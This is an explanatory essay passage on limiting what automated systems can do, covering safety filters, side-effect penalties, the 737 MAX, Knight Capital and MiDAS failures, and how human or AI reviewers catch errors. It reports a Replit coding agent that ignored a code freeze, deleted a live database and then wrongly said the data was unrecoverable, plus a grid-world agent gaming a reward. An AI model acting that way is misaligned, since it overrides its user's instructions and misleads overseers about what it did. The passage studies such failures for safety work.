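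Filters also solve a problem with testing. Error-free trials of one version of a model may not apply to the next, but a filter's safety proof doesn't depend on the controller behind it. Engineers can replace the controller without repeating the proof, though they still need to test whether the new one does its job. Hobbs and colleagues warn against using a filter as a substitute for any confidence in the main controller. If the controller constantly pushes against the limit, any flaw in the limit is more likely to cause a failure.

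### Scoring actions that can't be undone

Nobody can list everything a household robot might break, so researchers in reinforcement learning have looked for a general score of how much an action reduces the options available later. They subtract this score from the robot's reward.

*Relative reachability* is one such score. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines how reachable a state $s$ is from the current state $x$ as

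$$R(x; s) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;s)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is a way of behaving, $N_\pi(x;s)$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $s$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state three steps away scores 0.97, a state 30 steps away scores 0.74, and a state the robot can never reach scores 0. The measure therefore covers both whether the robot can undo something and how long that takes. The penalty compares the robot's new state $x$ with the state $x'$ that would have followed if it had done nothing, averaged over all states $S$:

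$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(x'; s) - R(x; s),\, 0\right).$$

If half of all states include an intact vase, breaking it makes that half unreachable, and the penalty is large.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues tested several comparisons in small grid worlds and found that the choice mattered. A robot that had to keep the world close to its starting state interfered with people's irreversible actions, such as eating sushi. When they compared the world with one in which the robot had never acted, it could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, where it would break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

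*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designers give the robot some extra goals, and $Q_i(x, a)$ measures how well it could achieve goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $x$. The penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i \left| Q_i(x,a) - Q_i(x,\varnothing) \right|,$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $\lambda$ sets the weight. Gains count as well as losses, so the robot also pays for acquiring abilities that it doesn't need for its task. Alexander Turner and colleagues found that AUP produced cautious but effective behaviour in grid worlds even when they chose the extra goals at random. They later tried it in much larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules. With one random extra goal, the agent finished its task and avoided many side effects at a modest cost in performance. "Many" is encouraging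 for a method with no list of forbidden effects, but it is much weaker than what a shield offers.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and a related method measure what the robot itself can still do, and proposes protecting the options of the people affected instead. A robot that locks someone out of a room may lose none of its own options if it has the key. The proposal also puts the effect on people before the robot's task, so the robot pursues its goal using only actions that pass a test of that effect. Some earlier work put the task first and reduced side effects only as far as the task allowed.

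A system with a penalty will also break the vase if the reward for doing so is large enough, as when the penalty is 5 and the reward for taking the shortcut is 6. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's fixed weight $\lambda$ with one that adjusts during use, which gives a formal guarantee on the rate of violations. This is progress for tasks in which a known number of small violations is acceptable. For error-critical tasks, the guaranteed rate would have to be extremely low, and someone would still have to decide what counts as a violation.

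Other researchers have had programs learn from observation which actions can be reversed. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this approach to Grinsztajn and colleagues, who used the order of events in 2021. If a model can always identify which of two pictures came first, as it could with an intact vase and its fragments, the change between them is probably irreversible. The method requires examples, so it is least reliable for rare actions that nobody has seen before.

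### What the limits cost

All these methods make systems somewhat less useful. When *SkillGuard* (2026) denied AI agents any permission not declared beforehand, their success rate on harmless tasks fell from 87.1% to 80.6%. Keeping a system usable can also mean accepting less safety. The F-16 system has a "min" mode with smaller margins, because the normal margins would trigger it too often during low-level flying. Pilots who choose that mode get fewer interruptions but less protection.

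Much of the lost usefulness comes from uncertainty about the model. On a wet road, the car's brakes might manage only 4 metres per second squared instead of 8. A filter that assumes dry brakes would let the car approach at 28 metres per second when the wall is 50 metres away. On the wet road, the car would then hit the wall at 20 metres per second, even though the filter worked as designed. Engineers can calculate the safe set for wet brakes instead, but then the car may do no more than 20 metres per second at that distance, even when the road is dry. A sensor that detects rain would recover some of the speed, but safety would then also depend on the sensor working.

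Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that a shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states, and consider this unavoidable if the safe actions depend on the state. They are right, though engineers can often use bounds instead of an accurate model. The tank's shield needs only the maximum and minimum flow rates. For a social or financial system, even the bounds may be guesswork, and the "state" of a company is harder to determine than the level of a tank.

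The guarantee also covers only the written rules. The water-tank shield prevents overflow but would let the program heat the water until it scalded someone, because none of its rules cover temperature. Filters for driving have mostly checked for collisions and road boundaries, so a car could pass every check and still take a turn that makes its destination unreachable. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds checks on whether the vehicle can still finish its mission after a command, for instance by reaching its checkpoints without entering restricted areas or using up its remaining budget.

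Adding rules can create conflicts between them. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone at once. If separate filters handle the two dangers, the ground filter may act first and steer the aircraft into the zone. A single filter that accounts for both could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to build. Hobbs and colleagues also ask how the filters themselves should be checked, which is harder for a single filter because it is more complicated.

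## When does a small action set still do great harm?

Even a perfect filter is little help if the actions it allows can do great harm. In several disasters, a system caused enormous damage while taking only actions its designers had approved. Investigators later identified a different wrong assumption about those actions in each case.

### Small steps that add up

The Boeing 737 MAX has a flight-control program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Its main action is to lower the aircraft's nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when it was already pointing high. In the original design, MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the measured angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with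 the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer for up to about ten seconds.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators, MCAS then lowered the nose for ten seconds, the pilots raised it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, and about five seconds after they let go, MCAS lowered it again. Later in the flight, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement, though the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Another faulty reading set MCAS off on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March, and 157 people died.

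The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), traced the repetition to two features of the design. Releasing the trim switch reset MCAS, so each correction by the pilots allowed another command. Each command also moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position, and the commands could add up because Boeing had limited each movement but not the total. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 2.7 degrees in ten seconds. If pilots reversed nine-tenths of that each time, ten commands would still leave the stabilizer 2.7 degrees out of place.

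Boeing considered repeated mistaken activations and concluded that several were no worse than one, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of the FAA and foreign regulators. That conclusion follows if the crew restores the aircraft's balance after each activation, as Boeing assumed they would. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, by which time the stabilizer would have moved only a little over one degree. The panel found no studies to support the official guidance behind the four-second figure.

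Boeing had evidence against it. The House Transportation Committee's investigation of the crashes found that, in a 2012 simulator test, one Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and rated the outcome "catastrophic". In December 2015, an engineer asked whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, another wrote that he didn't think repeated activation was a safety issue, except that pilots could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Boeing decided against a redesign at a meeting two days later.

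The simulator tests had also made the pilots' job too easy. The NTSB says Boeing's testers moved the stabilizer but didn't reproduce the other effects of a failed sensor. On the real flights, the pilots also had to deal with a shaking control column and warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

Indonesian investigators found that maintenance problems and pilot errors contributed to the Lion Air crash along with MCAS (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, cut the power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely. But a limit that depends on which crew is flying is weak. The FAA now requires that safe flight after a stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

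Boeing's new software compares both sensors and allows one activation each time the angle becomes too high. It also stops moving the stabilizer before the pilots lose the ability to control the nose with the column alone. This last change is the most useful to copy because it limits the stabilizer's position instead of the size of each movement. That limit should hold even if both sensors are wrong or the command repeats.

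### Four million small trades

Repeating an action is more dangerous when it happens fast. Knight Capital, a US broker, had a program called SMARS that split customers' share orders into smaller orders for the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, SMARS received 212 small orders and made 4 million trades from them in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars. The average trade was for about 99 shares and lost about 115 dollars, so a limit on trade size would have had to be impractically low to prevent the loss.

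The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the US regulator's findings, explains the fault. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's request had been filled. In 2005, programmers moved the counter elsewhere in the code and didn't retest Power Peg. In 2012, they reused Power Peg's old activation flag to switch on a new function, but a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. When orders with the flag reached the eighth server, it ran Power Peg without the counter and kept sending orders after the customers' requests had been filled.

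Knight did have limits. One kept each order's price within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not restrict the number of orders, and it didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Another was a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but nothing stopped trading when the account passed it. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limit, gave no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

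By the end, Knight unintentionally held 3.5 billion dollars of shares and owed another 3.15 billion dollars' worth. Its positions had grown by an average of about 2.5 million dollars per second, so an automatic stop at 2 million dollars would have acted almost at once. It would sometimes have stopped legitimate trading too, a real cost for a firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading. But the faulty trading cost Knight about 10 million dollars per minute, so the firm could have afforded many false alarms.

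Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, a normal precaution after a bad update. This made the problem worse, because the flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers as well.

According to the SEC, Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check needs no knowledge of Power Peg or any other particular bug. Knight had tended to fix only the most recent problem. After it lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011 by trading on leftover test data, it changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under a rule that requires brokers to have automatic controls on their access to markets.

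### A choice between two verdicts

Counting and capping a system's actions does not help much when a single permitted action can ruin someone. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for discrepancies in the records of people who had claimed benefits. When it found one, it could start a process that ended in a finding of fraud without a staff member deciding anything. People found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

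In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a US federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of the process. MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the person had intentionally given false information. If no answer came within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. Many people had stopped claiming by then and no longer checked the online accounts where the questionnaires arrived, so MiDAS recorded fraud against people who had not read the questions.

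Claimants also objected to the way the program spread earnings over time. Suppose somebody earns 650 dollars a week for ten weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the last three weeks of the quarter. The employer reports 6,500 dollars for the quarter. The program would spread that evenly over 13 weeks and count 500 dollars for each, including the three weeks in which the person truthfully reported earning nothing.

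The agency later reviewed its findings from the first two years and concluded that about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of some 22,600 in which staff had played a part. That is about 44,000 mistaken findings. The commonly cited figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 of the automated cases. The lower error rate in cases with staff involvement doesn't prove that the staff helped that much, since the two groups of cases may have differed.

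MiDAS's action set was tiny, but that did not make it well constrained. A better set would have included a mild action for unclear cases, such as sending the file to an investigator while the benefits stayed in place, and would have made that the default when nobody answered. Sending a letter by post would have been a cheap first step.

### One tool, almost any action

MCAS, SMARS and MiDAS each had a short list of actions that an engineer could write down. An engineer can't do this for many AI agents, because their lists name tools, and each tool covers a vast range of actions. "Run a command" includes deleting every file the account can reach. "Use e-mail" includes accepting a contract, and often taking over other accounts too, since many services send password-reset links by e-mail. The computer-use agents that IMDA describes show that a browser allows at least as wide a range of actions.

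Forbidding particular commands does little to limit what an AI system can do with a command line. A system that may not use the usual delete command can still overwrite a file with nothing, or write a short script that deletes it. Restricting the account the system runs under is more effective, because an account without permission to delete files can't delete them, whatever command the system uses.

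An agent can also use another agent as a tool. IMDA describes systems in which a supervising agent calls specialist agents, and notes that a company can set each specialist's tools and permissions separately. That helps if the specialists reject unsuitable requests, but if they carry out every request, the supervisor's action set in effect includes all of theirs, even if its own list of tools has one entry.

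In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then incorrectly told him that the data could not be restored. *Fortune* and other outlets reported the incident. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it publicly, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible.

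The freeze was only an instruction. The agent could still change the live database, so Lemkin's data was safe only if the agent obeyed him. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that change, a mistaken command during development should destroy only test data. He also said that Replit had backups, which is why the loss was not permanent.

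### Harmless one at a time

Some harms require two or more permitted actions in a certain order. Suppose an office agent may read personnel files, because it prepares contracts, and may send e-mails to customers, because it answers complaints. If it reads a salary file and then e-mails the figures to a customer, it has leaked them using only permitted actions.

Checking by hand for harmful sequences of actions is impractical beyond a few steps. An agent with 20 permitted actions can take them in 400 sequences of two, 8,000 of three and 3.2 million of five. A reviewer who approves each of the 20 actions individually has not checked any of these sequences.

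A filter that looks ahead can block harmful sequences of actions, but only if its record of the current state includes the relevant history. For the office agent, that record must show whether the agent has read a personnel file since starting the task. If it has, the filter can block all outgoing e-mail until somebody clears the agent's memory. This crude rule also blocks harmless messages. The company could instead use two agents, one for contracts and one for complaints, and let them exchange only a few fixed kinds of message. If they can send each other free text, the salary figures can still leak.

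Knight's repair was also a harmful sequence. Removing an update is normally one of the safest things an engineer can do, but it was unsafe here because customers' orders already carried the reused flag. Anyone who lists "undo the last change" as an action that is always permitted should check what else has changed since.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Failing to act can cause harm, but designers tend to leave "do nothing" off the list of a system's possible actions. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays might have only one action, moving a patient to the front of the queue. If it moves the wrong patient, a doctor wastes a few minutes. If it fails to move a patient with a collapsed lung, that patient may die waiting, especially if staff have come to treat the scans it leaves in place as routine. Taking the action away would not make the program safe, because the harm comes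 from not acting.

Stopping halfway is a related problem. According to the NTSB, the crew of the Ethiopian flight appear to have switched off power to the stabilizer motor. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim while the stabilizer was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. A hand wheel can also move the stabilizer, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that it becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and further out of balance. About half a minute before the crash, the electric trim was working again, which suggests somebody had restored the power. The pilots made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose.

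Cutting the power left the stabilizer stuck in a bad position. Similarly, switching off SMARS would have stopped the trading but left Knight holding billions of dollars of shares whose prices kept moving. A safe fallback therefore needs a way back to a tolerable state that works from the states the system's errors are likely to produce. Boeing's revised MCAS achieves this partly by never moving the stabilizer further than the pilots can compensate for.

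### The list on paper and the real one

This analysis is useful only if it covers the right list of actions. Boeing originally designed MCAS to act at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing. The safety analysis covered Revision C of the requirements, which had only the high-speed values, but regulators certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing saw no need for an update because it had considered the high-speed case the critical one. It had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator after the change, but they kept the original hazard rating.

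Some of the people who needed to know about the change didn't. According to AINonline (2020), the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but "key" certification engineers and the officials who approve pilot training said they did not. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 certification tasks to Boeing, according to the House Transportation Committee. When a Boeing engineer asked in June 2016 what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it had no such function.

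Safeguards can be missing in the same way. All MAX aircraft were supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the FAA found that the warning worked only if the airline had also chosen an optional display.

Knight's actual action set included a function that the firm had not used for nine years. Its written description of its systems and controls was also a year out of date. The compliance department did not add one trading desk to that description until July 2012, weeks before the disaster, although the desk had been making erroneous trades for months. AI developers had the same trouble with their own boundaries in 2026, when misconfigured tests let models reach real systems.

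A list of actions written from memory or from the design documents may therefore be wrong about what the system can do. Engineers can check it by examining the deployed version to find out what its accounts, code and connections allow. They can also try forbidden actions in a safe copy to see whether anything blocks them. These checks won't find everything and have to be repeated after each update or new permission, but they would have been a good way to find a server that still ran Power Peg.

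### Questions for a list of permitted actions

A designer who has a list of permitted actions should ask:

- If the system repeats this action as fast as it can until somebody notices, how much harm will it do? What stops it automatically?
- Does the limit apply to each step or to the state that the steps produce?
- Which inputs can trigger the action, and what happens if one of them is wrong?
- What is the mildest action available when the evidence is unclear? Does the system take it if the person affected doesn't reply?
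- Can the system fill in a command, message or web address freely? If so, what is the worst thing that somebody could make it write there?
- Which permitted actions would be harmful together, and does the filter record enough history to notice?
- What happens if the system stops now, or halfway through, and who can restore a safe state?
- When did somebody last test what the deployed version can do with its current permissions?

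## Can a reviewer make up for a system's errors?

Several grading schemes have looser requirements when a person approves what a system does. Under the US military standard, a program that only suggests insulin doses can get a milder grade than one that delivers them, and the nuclear regulators reserve region four for AI that people can't check in time. These schemes rely on the reviewer to catch most of the system's errors. Whether the reviewer can do this depends on how many errors they miss in general, and on whether they tend to miss the particular errors the system makes.

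### Errors that get past both

Suppose a program gets 2% of supplier payments wrong, and a reviewer must approve each payment before it goes out. To test the reviewer, the company plants some wrong payments that the program didn't produce, and the reviewer misses 10% of them. If the reviewer also misses 10% of the program's own errors, 0.2% of payments go out wrong. If the reviewer misses 40% of them instead, 0.8% go out wrong.

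Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, building on a 1985 model by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of programs that fail together. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the system gets case $x$ wrong, and $t(x)$ the probability that the reviewer misses an error in that case. If chance affects the two separately within each case, the share of cases in which an error gets past both is

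$$P_{\text{escape}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \operatorname{Cov}(b,t).$$

The first term is the product of the two average rates, 2% and 10%, which is 0.2%. The second term, the covariance, is positive when the reviewer tends to miss errors in the same cases where the system tends to make them. In the bad version of the example, the covariance is 0.6%, three times the first term.

This can happen even when everyone is careful. Say a fifth of the payments are hard to check because the contracts behind them are complicated. The program gets 10% of the hard ones wrong and none of the others, so its overall error rate is 2%. The reviewer misses 40% of the errors planted in hard payments and 2.5% of those planted in easy ones, so the reviewer's overall miss rate is 10%. But all of the program's own errors are in the hard payments, so the reviewer misses 40% of them.

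Ghanem defines the *coincident-failure ratio*, $\rho$, as the actual escape rate divided by the product of the averages. It is 1 if the system and the reviewer fail independently, and it is 4 in this example. It can be below 1 if the reviewer is especially good at spotting this system's errors.

The difference is large enough to affect a system's grade. Each safety integrity level represents a factor of ten, so a reviewer who misses 10% of a system's errors is equivalent to about one level. A reviewer who misses 40% reduces errors only by a factor of 2.5, which is equivalent to less than half a level. The break-even rule for dropping review should also use 40% for $m$.

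### Twenty-seven programs for one job

A second program can also act as a reviewer. In *N-version programming*, for example, separately written versions of a program vote on each output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

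Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

One of the shared mistakes concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The students' training doesn't seem to explain the overlap, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everybody, which is what the covariance term describes.

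The experiment used one problem, and no program was much longer than 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misstating what Knight and Leveson had done.

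### The same experiment with coding agents

AI has made it cheap to write 27 versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents running 23 different models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. Across a million inputs, 27 of these programs never failed, but two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115.

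Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much bigger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of several agents.

Ron and colleagues also simulated majority votes among every possible trio of programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of the total for all 48, and without it the average for single programs would have been 173. Voting was excellent protection against one bad program but much weaker against the common mistake, because two programs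 that make the same mistake outvote the third.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, of 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. A majority vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all five solutions came from the same model, the share was 24%. Asking a model for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Many of the 12 models were small or old, so the exact figures may not apply to the best current ones.

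More capable models may not solve the problem. Ghanem cites a 2025 study in which Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A company that wants one AI to check another should at least use a different model for each. It should then measure $\rho$ rather than assume that models with different names make different errors, because rival developers train on much of the same public data. Where there is a definite rule, such as not paying the same invoice twice, an ordinary program that checks it is a better reviewer. The program doesn't share the model's blind spots, but it can find only violations of that rule.

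### What automation leaves to people

A human reviewer seems more likely to be independent, since people and neural networks learn in very different ways. But reviewing changes the person who does it. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes how this happens in process plants and on flight decks.

Her argument starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to include the hardest cases. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

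Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge says that after months of watching a machine, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. In manually run plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but operators responding to an alarm don't have that time. Something has also usually gone wrong by the time they take over, so they need more skill than usual.

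Watching isn't much easier, because attention lapses within about half an hour when little changes. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control.

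The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that the operator has to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes them better than the operator does. She calls this an impossible task, because the operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must also be automatic, and if that response can't be made reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. To prepare for slower failures, operators can run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. She thinks the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get practice at work.

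The paper argues from experience and earlier studies, and it doesn't measure how much skill operators lose. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, objects that human factors research treats variation in human performance as a liability, although few of the field's own solutions would work without it. Bainbridge partly agrees, noting that written procedures can't cover every event and that operators have to fill in the gaps. The disagreement matters less for routine approvals, where the reviewer sees hundreds of similar requests and has few gaps to fill.

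### People checking AI

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Ghanem reports that a review by Parasuraman and Manzey found related lapses of attention in both experts and novices, which training did little to prevent. He also describes an experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

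*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54.

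Two tasks from a single team show the difference.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the person's and the AI's mistakes on the hotel reviews were independent, at least one of them would have been right 88% of the time. Together they were right only 69% of the time, so people probably had trouble deciding whether to trust the AI or themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. If they are right, human review is less effective when the system outperforms its reviewers, and there are probably more such systems now than in 2023.

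These averages mostly give the same weight to allowing a wrong action and stopping a good one, so they don't show that review makes a dangerous system more dangerous. If a system proposes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are wrong, and a reviewer stops 120 of the wrong ones and 490 good ones, accuracy falls from 98% to 94.3%. That would count as a loss in such an experiment, but the number of harmful actions falls from 200 to 80. If refusing an action is safe and has little downside, the reviewer has done a good job. The experiments are more worrying for decisions such as whether to treat a patient, where a wrong refusal can also do serious harm.

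The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included a condition with such feedback.

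When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include no gain. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so the studies that gave it may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, it makes sense that people can't learn when to distrust a system if they never find out when it was wrong. Reviewers who approve an agent's requests all day are often in this position, since they may never see the results.

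Berger and colleagues also note that people and AI reliably do better together when they judge separately and a formula combines their answers. This is good evidence for review in which the reviewer judges before seeing the machine's answer.

### What a reviewer needs

Ghanem turns findings like these into conditions for effective review, each with something an organisation can measure. The main ones are below, slightly rearranged.

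| Condition | What it means | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The decision can wait for as long as a competent reviewer needs | Compare the usual review time with the time available |
| Information | The reviewer sees the evidence, its source and the system's uncertainty | Look for missing items in past decision records |
| Competence | The reviewer could do the task unaided and practises doing so | Test the reviewer on planted errors without the system's help |
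| Authority | The reviewer can refuse the action or halt the system before the harm occurs | Hold drills and time them |
| Independence | The reviewer reaches a judgement before seeing the system's, and doesn't work for the team that built it | Count how often the two disagree |

Counting how often a reviewer disagrees with the system is easy and can provide strong evidence that the reviewer isn't checking its requests. If a system gets 2% of its actions wrong, 1,000 requests contain about 20 errors, and even a reviewer who misses 40% of them should refuse about 12. Such a reviewer has about a six in a million chance of finding nothing to refuse, so someone who has approved all 1,000 is almost certainly not reviewing them. But refusing 12 requests doesn't show that a reviewer is checking them, because the reviewer could have picked those 12 at random.

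Planted errors are more informative, and they keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find. Bainbridge warned that a similar method, artificially raising a computer's failure rate to hold the operator's attention, would make the operator stop trusting the computer. An organisation can probably avoid this by telling reviewers that it plants errors and revealing each one afterwards, so that nobody blames the system for it. Revealing the errors also gives reviewers some of the feedback that the experiments lacked.

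Asking the reviewer for a judgement first is the best supported of these measures. Ghanem cites experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced over-reliance on AI. But it also removes much of the benefit of the system, because the reviewer has to do the work again. That is reasonable for a drug dose or a large payment, but people will find ways around it if they have to do it for hundreds of small requests a day.

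### Checking a sample afterwards

A reviewer can instead let small requests through and examine some later. If a shop's program makes 1,000 refunds a day, a reviewer with 400 minutes has only 24 seconds to approve each one, but could audit 50 of them afterwards for eight minutes each, which is long enough to read the correspondence and look up the order.

Ghanem predicts, as a hypothesis to test, that auditing a sample will catch more than approving every action when volume is high. This seems unlikely for individual errors, because an auditor who checks a random 5% of refunds will find at most about 5% of the wrong ones, and even a bored approver may do better. The prediction is more plausible for faults that cause many errors. An auditor who understands one wrong refund can have its cause fixed, which prevents later errors of the same kind, while an approver with 24 seconds to decide may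 just refuse the refund and move on.

How long that takes depends on how common the errors are. Suppose an update makes 2% of refunds wrong. A random daily sample of 50 contains at least one wrong refund with probability $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%, and after three days the probability is 95%. By then, the shop has sent out about 60 wrong refunds, which cost it 3,000 dollars at 50 dollars each. The same number of wrong supplier payments at 50,000 dollars each would cost 3 million. If the fault affected one refund in 10,000, the auditor would need 600 days to reach 95%.

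Auditing a sample is therefore enough when errors are minor or easy to undo, come from faults that recur often, and can cause only a capped total loss before anyone finds out. Password resets at Dayos, the automation company that audits its ticketing agent every two weeks, fit this description well. Auditing a sample is not enough for an action that could ruin someone the first time it goes wrong, even if it rarely goes wrong. Some actions, such as blocking an attack on a network, must happen faster than anyone could approve them. Ghanem would let a machine take these alone only within limits that an accountable person has set in advance, and only if somebody can reverse them.

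Even where a person approves every action, audits can show how many errors get past the reviewer. The auditor examines a random sample of approved actions without seeing the reviewer's reasons. Among 1,000 approved supplier payments, the auditor should find about two errors if the reviewer and the program fail independently, and about eight if the reviewer misses this program's errors four times as often as other errors.

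## How do laws and official frameworks sort AI deployments?

Audits can measure how well a system and its reviewers perform together, but only once the system is running. Lawmakers have to sort systems before then, usually without seeing them, so they rely on descriptions of what a system is for, whom it affects and what part it plays in a decision, among other facts. Different jurisdictions weigh these facts differently, so the same tool can fall into a strict class in the EU and a mild one in Canada.

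### The European Union: what a system is for

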